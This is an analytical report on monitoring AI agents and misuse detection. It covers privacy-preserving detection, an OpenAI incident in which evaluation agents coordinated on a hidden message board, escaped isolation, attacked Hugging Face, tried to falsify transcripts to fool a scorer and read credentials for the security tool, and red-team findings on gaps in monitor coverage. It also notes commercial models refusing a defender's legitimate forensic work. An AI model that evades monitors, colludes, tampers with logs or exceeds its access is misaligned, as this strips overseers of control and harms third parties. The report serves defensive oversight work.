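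Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to keep comparing interactions without access to their text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI can act on this signal, and a customer who thinks it is wrong can choose to share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

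Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement. It entered public beta in late November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Automated systems examine a moving window of the customer's traffic for signs of offensive cyber work or stolen credentials, and the customer's own staff receive and investigate the alerts. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention, although it maintained that effective detection required stored data. Anthropic therefore, by its own reasoning, accepted weaker detection during those months to keep its customers.

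Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, for instance when someone has stolen an employee's login, but less sense when the customer is the attacker and would learn that it had been detected. The companies limit that risk by offering these arrangements to approved organizations. Under its terms, OpenAI can also withdraw the no-retention option for particular models and customers, after written notice, to investigate severe risks, and can have people read the content its classifiers flag.

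Separate storage may also limit what a monitor can find. Comparing two sessions from the same bank is straightforward when the bank holds both. But if an attacker used accounts at the bank and at a retailer, some data would have to leave each company's storage before anyone could connect the two. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite coordination across accounts as a reason for their systems, but it is unclear from their announcements how far they compare activity across customers.

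Storing summaries is one way to share less data. Magnet needs only a row of ones and zeros for each user once its model has read a session, and TwinGate can compare embeddings without keeping the original text. Both kinds of record still reveal some information. For example, an entry showing that a user obtained a password-capturing form suggests wrongdoing but leaves out the surrounding conversation that might explain it. If the provider has deleted that conversation, the user can't point to it in an appeal.

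Summaries also make it tempting to keep records longer, and with Magnet this could cause errors as well as harm privacy. Its inventory never shrinks, so a security teacher who produced one component a year would eventually look like someone assembling an attack. Deleting old entries would prevent that, but would also let a slow enough attack go unnoticed. The 30 days Anthropic chose would have covered the four-day attack on Taiwan's government, but an espionage group that returned to a target every few months would leave little for the monitor to connect in any 30-day period.

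The privacy objection is strongest against indefinite storage and against employees reading conversations that nothing has flagged. It is weaker against short-term automated comparison in which a person sees only a few well-supported cases. The case for that kind of monitoring depends on how many attacks it catches and how many innocent users it flags, but neither company's announcement gives those figures. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that customers in the beta keep the covered prompts and responses and investigate the alerts internally, so Anthropic will learn how many alerts are false only if those customers tell it.

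## Overseeing many agents inside one organization

A company should find it easier to watch its own agents than its customers' agents. It controls every account, it knows which runs belong to which project, and it can read everything the agents write without invading a customer's privacy. OpenAI had these advantages in July 2026, but it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

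### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI was running two kinds of monitor that summer. Security software monitored the research network for signs of intrusion, and AI models read the reasoning of other AI models, mostly coding agents that staff used and models in training. OpenAI had not used the AI monitors on the ExploitGym tests, so every warning came from the security software or from employees who happened to see something.

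| Date (2026) | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Security software flagged scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
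| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known weaknesses; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Security software flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI described much of this at the Black Hat security conference in August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first internal break-in to weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, while SC Media (2026) reports a similar incident only days before. Both accounts fit the timeline, because agents first exploited the shared service on May 26 and still controlled it in early July.

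No monitor connected the July 19 alert to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, concludes that the attack was slow enough to stop and that the failure was human. The dates mostly support this. The break-in at Hugging Face came more than six weeks after the first sighting of the message board and two weeks after the June alert. But once agents had a way in, they moved faster than the people responding to them. On July 19, they had read 956 stored passwords and keys within three hours of the alert.

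### Isolation between runs

OpenAI gave each agent its own sealed environment but let the agents download software packages from one shared service, using one shared credential. The agents used that service as the message board. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Within two days of the tests restarting, agents found another way to post messages.

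Runs that never overlap in time can also affect one another. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. Isolation therefore requires clearing what one run leaves behind before the next begins, as well as separating runs that are active at the same time.

OpenAI responded in July by removing the service from this research environment, requiring every workload there to run in its own small virtual machine and, at first, blocking all outgoing network traffic. For the longer term, it describes two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work, so that an agent that gets past one is still restricted by the other. Its August report lists these controls under "Changes made", though it describes several as still under way.

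Independent layers are a sound principle, but there is no public evidence yet that the new ones work. OpenAI had also tested and validated the old environment, and agents escaped it by combining previously unknown flaws. Another internal test would be weak reassurance, particularly if the testers were less persistent than the agents.

### Watching the services that agents share

Agents need some shared services to do useful work, and almost any service that stores what one agent writes and shows it to another can carry messages. The security software detected side effects of the agents' cooperation, such as network scanning and odd use of credentials, but raised no alert about the messages. Even a simple count of new entries might have attracted attention, because the agents posted more than a thousand messages within a few hours of starting the main board, in a service meant for downloading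 software.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to monitor the sequence of an agent's actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server are each routine. In a group of agents, the sequence may be spread across several transcripts, with one agent finding the credential and another using it. A monitor that follows each agent separately would miss that connection unless it also read the shared service.

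OpenAI says it is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and monitoring its networks and accounts more consistently. It is also writing rules for which events staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between runs. These are plans, with no published results. OpenAI has shown that its monitors can find unauthorized messages by searching the reasoning in old training runs, but by then it knew what to look for.

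Public websites are harder to monitor because the company doesn't run them. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* stresses that outside researchers found the agents' messages there by searching the open web. Although a company can't watch every wiki, it can monitor what its own agents send out. An automated alert on July 19 started the investigation that led OpenAI to its agents, so the article overstates its case when it says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever found an agent breakout by automated detection.

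### Records that agents cannot alter

Agents can mislead a monitor by tampering with the transcripts it reads. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in doing this, and that more than 15% of the main coordinator's assignments concerned ways to do it. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. By July 13, they had not found a way to change existing entries.

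The two investigations seem to disagree about how far the tampering got. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both could be right if METR received a different copy of the record from the protected one the monitors use. In that case, OpenAI should give investigators the protected copy.

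The agents' access on July 19 is more worrying than the falsified entries because the secrets they read included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm that day. An agent with that kind of access may be able to interfere with the monitoring, so the monitoring system needs credentials and storage that are inaccessible from the environment it monitors.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input. He also argues that they should protect the systems that record and display this output the way they would protect any critical security system. He notes that agents are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that gives companies some time to build such protection. Rein's proposal is a design principle, and he does not claim that any laboratory has met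 it.

An outside test of OpenAI's monitors found that they needed this protection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and examined how much agent activity the monitoring system covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

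### Who assigned what to whom

After an incident, a company has to find every agent that took part and every task that came from a bad instruction. METR had to reconstruct this from the messages. Its investigators had read tens of thousands of them, largely with the help of AI, but until their third visit to OpenAI they mistakenly believed that the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project.

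OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets an agent launch sub-agents and exchange information with them. Such a tool could record every assignment automatically. The message board kept no record of assignments, and most of its messages were unsigned. OpenAI's plan of action treats unauthorized coordination as a reason to raise an alarm but does not mention a map of assignments across runs, so this requirement is further from being met than the others.

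Such a map would mainly help responders trace the main coordinator's assignments. These had spread widely, in some cases through other agents, and a map would let responders find every agent that received them without reading every transcript. Finding a single leader would matter less, because different agents led the attack on Hugging Face and stopping the main coordinator would have left most of the group at work.

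### Reading at the scale at which agents write

The agents produced more output than people could have read, so the company needs AI monitors and needs to know which output they don't cover. Rein and Kaufman's exercise produced estimates of how much internal traffic was eligible for monitoring on July 21. The estimate was roughly 75 to 94% for agents that used OpenAI's programming interface and ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

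These percentages matter less than where the gaps are. If a monitor covered a random 75% of agents and caught every misbehaving agent it covered, a group of five would escape completely only about once in a thousand times (0.25^5). In July, however, the gap was an entire evaluation, and the monitors that read reasoning covered none of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board. A company should therefore find out which projects have no monitoring before it measures what share of its traffic is covered.

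OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it also requires them for all other tool use. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring. Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the expanded system, so its actual coverage is not public.

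Some evidence suggests that such a monitor works in live use. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot through a route it was not supposed to use. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the case three minutes later. One success doesn't show how many similar cases the monitor misses, but it is better evidence than OpenAI's retrospective estimate for the July attack.

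Investigators also need AI models that will process the material. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analyzing the attack because they could not distinguish a defender studying an exploit from an attacker writing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An organization should arrange access to such a model before an intrusion occurs.

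The method may also become less effective. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. A company that relies mainly on its agents' written reasoning will probably need other evidence, such as network records, more than it does now.

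### Authority to stop a whole group

In June, responders had traced the suspicious activity to its source and could have ended the run, but the on-call staff saw no need to. Staff then had to prove that something was wrong before they acted. OpenAI has since reversed that default for the most severe alerts, and the people it pages are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

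If this rule had applied to the July 19 alert, which came at 12:03 UTC, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33 if somebody had been paged immediately, or by about 13:03 if OpenAI had taken the full 30 minutes it allows itself to send the notification. The agents read the stored secrets at about 14:43, and responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

Stopping every related agent took much longer. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29. When it published its report, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt agents across the company by model, task or type of work, and a system to end an evaluation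 if nobody responds to an alert.

Slow responses are still a problem even with good detection. In the case where a monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, the run didn't end until two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most severe alerts. But a person can review an alert promptly and still leave an agent running for hours, and several hundred agents can do a great deal in that time.

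### The value of legitimate teamwork

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. It trains models to delegate and share information because this lets them work faster, and it sells products that depend on agents communicating. A ban on all communication would be the simplest way to stop dangerous cooperation, but it would give up these benefits to prevent a failure that occurred between agents with no legitimate reason to talk.

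The objection is weak for tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, so strict isolation would have had no downside and made the results more accurate. When agents share a task, the company can give them an official channel, record everything in it, and raise an alarm if they use any other. This would preserve most of the benefit of cooperation, since agents doing legitimate work rarely need to hide their messages from the company.

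Training models for teamwork may also lead to unwanted teamwork, as OpenAI believes happened here. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. If that training fails, giving agents an official channel will not keep them from using unofficial ones.

Communication can also restrain agents. OpenAI found that a few objected on the board to particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Such resistance is a poor safeguard, since many agents joined the attack anyway, but it suggests that a company should give agents a clear way to report problems to a person.

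### Monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic has had similar gaps. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The METR reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

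Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* outlines one incident from the risk report, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. This is the same kind of failure as OpenAI's, where monitors existed but did not cover the agents that mattered.

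The review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it can't establish how often agents escaped monitoring. Its criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but removed nothing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and published the findings. Auditing old runs can reveal a gap only after the agents have acted.

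### The case for outside investigators

A company that investigates itself decides what to look for and what to publish. The Next Web argues that OpenAI has disclosed categories of risk while withholding particular incidents. For example, when OpenAI announced that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, it had not told the public about the German wiki.

In the Australian case, OpenAI and the government gave separate accounts of what the agent did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public healthcare costs, and that OpenAI says it reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators had not yet confirmed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covers his criticism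 of OpenAI's response, but the government also had delays, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An independent investigator with both sides' logs could probably settle what the agent did.

Access for outsiders has improved quickly. In February and March 2026, METR ran a one-month pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ended almost four months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a one-time assessment can't replace continuous monitoring. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access"), the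 team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis.

An outside investigator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main findings openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Details of a monitoring system need similar protection because they could help an attacker or an agent avoid it. When evidence is withheld, readers have to trust the investigator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the investigator is independent and says clearly what is missing, as METR did.

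Investigators should also be able to return to check a company's fixes. Rein and Kaufman gave OpenAI a 61-page private report on its monitors, and OpenAI replied that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. A second visit would take fewer resources than the first and would test that claim directly, so outsiders wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

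## Oversight across companies, stolen accounts and open-weight models

An investigator with full access to OpenAI would learn nothing about the part of an attack that ran on another company's model. Even the two companies involved in the Hugging Face attack took days to connect their evidence, although both were willing to cooperate and all the agents ran on one company's models. The evidence is more scattered when a criminal uses several companies' models, other people's accounts or private machines.

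| Where the agents run | Who can read their work | Who else holds evidence | What could join it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies' models | Each provider, for its own model only | Victims; whoever recovers the attacker's files | Providers comparing targets and times |
| A provider's model, on stolen access keys | The provider, under the owner's name | The owner, in usage records and bills | The owner telling the provider which activity isn't theirs |
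| AI services that an intruder turns on in a victim's cloud account | The service's provider, if it keeps the text | The cloud host and the account's owner | The host asking the owner about unusual changes |
| Open-weight models on private machines | Only the attacker | Victims; a cloud host, if the attacker rents the machines | Victims comparing records; recovered files |

### Agents on several companies' models

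CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which a Chinese espionage group ran the ARTEX testing system on DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The campaign began on October 17, 2026, and targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, defense companies and telecommunications providers. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that planner and worker agents coordinated the intrusions while a person steered them. In one intrusion, the planners alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens.

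CrowdStrike, a security company, could not identify the second model, so the company that sells it may not know the model was used in the campaign. Most of what is public about the agents comes from a mistake by the attackers, and investigators can't count on attackers to make such mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the server that controlled the agents intermittently exposed their transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered some.

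Attacks are harder to detect when the evidence is spread over several companies, as the earlier invented example of eight suspicious sessions shows. A company that linked all eight sessions would put the probability of an attack at about 40%. If two companies had four sessions each, both would put it at 0.8%, and neither would have much reason to investigate. They could get back to 40% without sharing any conversations if each told the other that its evidence had multiplied the odds by 81. Together, that gives 81 × 81 = 6,561, the same factor as for all eight sessions.

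But the companies would first have to know that they were looking at the same operation. To find out, they would need to compare something specific, such as the address of Marlow's server. Marlow's own staff and contractors also send that address to AI models, so comparing targets would expose some innocent customers' activity to a second company.

### Stolen access keys

An API key is a long password that lets a program use a company's model, with the use billed to the key's owner. Anthropic explains that a stolen key gives the thief something to sell, computing at the owner's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to be the owner's. Cover is the main problem for oversight because monitors that compare accounts treat each account as one customer. They count an attacker with ten stolen keys as ten customers, and count a key's owner and its thief as one. A monitor such as Magnet,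 which keeps an inventory for each user, would add the thief's components to the owner's inventory.

Attackers can use stolen keys for weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The activist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal operation, stole several providers' keys from a single AI vendor, so one theft could give the attackers access to several companies' models. Those providers could also connect their evidence, because each had activity under the same vendor's name, and the vendor could have alerted all of them at once.

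Recognizing a stolen key can take information from both the provider and the owner. The provider has the requests but may not know what is normal for this customer, while the owner knows which programs should be running but may never look at the usage records. If someone suddenly uses an accounting firm's key to probe networks, the provider can ask the firm about it, which will be far more informative than another automated check. If the key was stolen, the provider should replace it rather than close the account, which would punish the victim. The new key can be stolen too. Anthropic found criminals whose malware stayed on victims' devices and collected the new credentials after a reset.

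Anthropic says the stolen keys in its cases came from customers' systems, not its own, and tells customers to protect their keys as carefully as any credential for a live system. That is sound advice, but it leaves most of the work to customers. Providers can also make a stolen key less useful, for instance by letting customers cap its spending or restrict it to their own network.

Unauthorized resellers make attribution even harder because they buy stolen keys and sell access to strangers, whose requests all arrive under the victim's name. One group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model and stole their Anthropic credentials. Some accounts that appear in an investigation may therefore belong to people who were looking for a cheaper subscription and had their credentials stolen.

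Intruders can also set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's research in which an attacker got in with an exposed access token, turned on the AI services, created computing machines and requested more graphics processors. The cloud host had to handle each step. A sudden request for a larger quota is a good time to check with the account's owner, because the host can delay approval without interrupting existing work. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) lists theft of computing resources among the motives for such intrusions.

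### Open-weight models on private machines

When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, no provider can log requests, block them or close the attacker's account. If the attacker rents the machine, the cloud host has billing and traffic records, but these may show only that somebody is running a large model. The agents' instructions and reasoning stay with the attacker unless investigators recover them.

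Withdrawing a tool doesn't remove the copies people already have. ARTEX's author withdrew it on October 8, 2026, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor, so an attacker who downloaded it could have become a victim too. Copies of a model's weights also remain in use after the developer stops offering them.

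Some apparently private systems rely on an outside provider. Criminals sold a toolkit called Xanthorox as a custom AI for attacks that would protect its users' privacy, but Google found that it passed requests to commercial models such as Gemini, Tom's Hardware reports. Reports that an attacker "used DeepSeek" are ambiguous because DeepSeek runs a paid service and also publishes model weights. The company may therefore have a full record of the requests or none.

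In the BOSSAI case, commercial models' refusals probably made the attacks less effective, because the local models the operator moved to were weaker. The case therefore only partly supports the usual objection to strict monitoring, that attackers will simply move to models nobody watches. The benefit of refusals will shrink if downloadable models become good enough for such attacks.

When attackers move to models on their own machines, providers also lose evidence of what they do. Anthropic could reconstruct GTG-1002's campaign and notify the affected organizations only because the group used Claude. Legitimate users can move too, and each unnecessary refusal gives them a reason to leave a monitored service. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when commercial safeguards blocked its investigation, and a penetration tester whose work is repeatedly blocked could do the same.

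### What a victim can observe

Marlow knows whether it agreed to a test, which no AI company can tell from an agent's commands. If Marlow's staff notice someone moving through the network, they can check their records for an authorized test. Victims also have evidence in all the cases above, whichever model the agents use and whoever pays for it.

Speed is one sign of an automated intrusion. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, Kapko (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations as saying that intruders working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while those using ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At 1,500 an hour, agents can issue 750 commands in the half hour a defender might spend checking an alert, which would take someone typing 40 an hour almost 19 hours. As with GTG-1002, though, high speed only suggests automation.

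Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, looks for more distinctive traces in the activity of OpenAI's escaped agents. Three may carry over to criminal systems:

- Agents store results so that they or other agents can use them later.
- Their activity comes in bursts with pauses between them, as they alternate between acting and reasoning.
- They label their work, and the labels can reveal how they divided it.

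The labels are the most useful of these signs for recognizing a team, because a single agent could also produce the speed and pauses. But OpenAI's agents improvised with public websites, where outsiders could read what they left. Fetterman points out that criminal systems mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of these traces. The three signs justify a closer look at an intrusion, but nobody has published figures on how often legitimate automated software also produces them.

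Even counting the break-ins is difficult for outsiders. Kapko reports that about 140 of the organizations Vapor Panda targeted were compromised, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News reports nine organizations with confirmed activity after a break-in. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. This increase covers only two months, and investigators who had just learned to recognize ARTEX would have found more cases even if attackers had not changed what they were doing.

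Basic defenses still matter because the agents mostly use familiar methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance against what it calls "machine-speed intrusions". In one of the Vapor Panda intrusions, the operator gave an agent authentication keys that the victim hadn't changed since 2022. Replacing those keys would have blocked that route for both human and machine attackers.

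A victim's report would be more useful if it reached the AI companies. Marlow could supply the times of the intrusion and the addresses involved, and each provider could search its records for them. Starting from a known crime instead of a vague suspicion would avoid many false alarms. The search would work only if the providers still had the records, which is another drawback of short retention periods.

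### Sharing between laboratories and with governments

AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all its member firms signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Its *FMF Information Sharing* dates the signing to March 2025 and gives attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as one example of what the agreement covers. Its *Progress Update* says the information-sharing system is now in place and its subjects include advanced cyber threats.

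The agreement is voluntary and concerns risks "unique to frontier AI". A new way around a model's safeguards clearly qualifies, but four mildly suspicious sessions that mention a haulage company may not. None of the six member companies makes DeepSeek, Grok or Kimi, so the agreement would have covered only one of the three providers behind CARLIY0S. In the Vapor Panda campaign, it might have covered the unidentified second model, but not DeepSeek.

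The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called in May for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. It also recommended learning from cybersecurity, where the exchange of threat information is more mature, and described voluntary briefings to governments. Outside the forum, Anthropic regularly gives its technical indicators and findings to partners in government and industry, according to Guru and colleagues. Much smaller organizations can also provide information. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research project that tracks the Wagner Group, though that case involved propaganda, not hacking.

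Cooperation among the largest companies grew in the autumn. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with its two main competitors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan a joint standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards could specify what providers should record and when they should warn each other, but a standards body would not by itself pass on evidence about an attack in progress.

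Competition law is a weaker obstacle to threat sharing than to some other kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special legal protection. Unlike such an agreement, telling a competitor which server an attacker used does not limit what customers can buy. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Congress added an explicit exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but gave the law an expiry date.

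A shared list of banned customers would be harder to defend legally and would spread each company's mistakes to the others. Suppose three companies serve the same million customers and each wrongly bans a different 1,000 of them. Those 3,000 people would each lose one service if the companies acted separately, but all three if the companies copied one another's bans. Many would be penetration testers, who could lose their livelihoods and might never learn which company had made the mistake. Companies should therefore share evidence that recipients can check themselves, and let each recipient decide what to do about the customer.

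### Identity checks and identifiers for agents

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, and they let a provider tell approved testers from strangers. But they don't show who is using an account after it has been opened. In attacks on other online services, GTG-50020 got past automated identity checks and took over sessions that victims had just verified with their own documents. Thieves are also likely to want verified accounts with relaxed safeguards. A provider that approves a testing firm should therefore keep checking that the account's activity fits the firm's work.

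Another proposal is to identify the agent as well as the customer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. This could include safety certifications or whom to contact if something goes wrong. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the idea and discuss ways to bind an agent to a legally responsible person or company, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

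If Marlow hired a testing firm, the firm's agents could present identifiers that Marlow's security software recognized. Marlow could then ignore their activity and examine everything else more closely. Legitimate testers would benefit because a quick check would replace a phone call or a blocked connection. Identifiers would also have helped the administrators of the German wiki, who had no one to contact about the thousands of names that OpenAI's agents had given themselves.

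Identifiers would do much less against someone who doesn't want to be identified. An attacker running an open-weight model has no reason to request one, and an agent using a stolen key could carry an identifier that named the key's owner. A missing identifier would be suspicious only if most legitimate agents had one. Websites could refuse all agents without one, but that would also exclude hobbyists, researchers and small companies.

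Giving each instance its own identifier would not connect the parts of a divided attack either, because the identifiers would all be different. They would have to lead back to the same customer, across companies if the attack used several. Somebody would then have a record of everything the customer's agents did on every service. To limit this harm, a system could let websites confirm that an agent has a responsible owner but reveal the owner's name only in an investigation.

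### A common vocabulary for orchestration

Companies also need shared terms to compare attacks. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 observations into the ATT&CK catalogue, but it had no codes for three behaviors they consider most dangerous: orchestrating the stages of an attack autonomously, changing plans in real time, and carrying out an attack with no human intervention. In June 2026 they were discussing additions with MITRE. The catalogue's October version has an entry on the breach in Mexico, but it describes a single incident and is not a code investigators can apply to others.

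A code for orchestration would let companies count such attacks, which Guru and colleagues could not do. Victims would often have to guess whether it applied. Marlow might record a scan, a login and a copied database but have no way to know whether a person, a script or a planning agent had chosen the order. The provider of the planning model would have better evidence. To be useful, the code would therefore need to specify what evidence justifies its use, or investigators would apply it to any intrusion that moves quickly.

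### Duties to report an incident

Voluntary sharing misses companies that prefer not to share, so the law matters too. In the EU, the relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 Directive on network security and the AI Act. In the US, they include the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The table gives their main terms as adopted.

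| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whoever controls the personal data | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Organizations in listed sectors | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
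| SEC rules | US public companies | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgment |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the implementing rule is in force | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |
| California's act | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, such as a catastrophe with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | 15 days |

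These duties apply much more reliably to victims than to AI companies. If agents stole the personal data of Marlow's European customers, Marlow would almost certainly have to report the breach under the GDPR. NIS2 might not apply, since its list of transport operators does not obviously include an ordinary haulage company. Marlow's report would describe the stolen records but probably not which models were involved, because Marlow would have no way to find out.

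The AI developers may well not have to report the attack. The theft of one company's customer records falls far below California's threshold. The EU definition of a serious incident is broader because it also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and a lawyer could argue that a large theft of personal data qualifies. Even then, each developer would report on its own model, and these laws don't require it to find out whose models carried out the rest of the attack. The AI Act's reporting duty also applies to open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but their developers may first hear of an attack from the news.

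Companies that do file reports send them to different agencies. Marlow would notify a data protection authority, while a developer would notify the EU's AI Office, so two agencies could hold descriptions of the same attack without realizing it. They could match the reports if both included the times and addresses involved, which would require much less personal data than exchanging conversations. The owner of a stolen key might have no duty to notify anyone if the thief took only the key.
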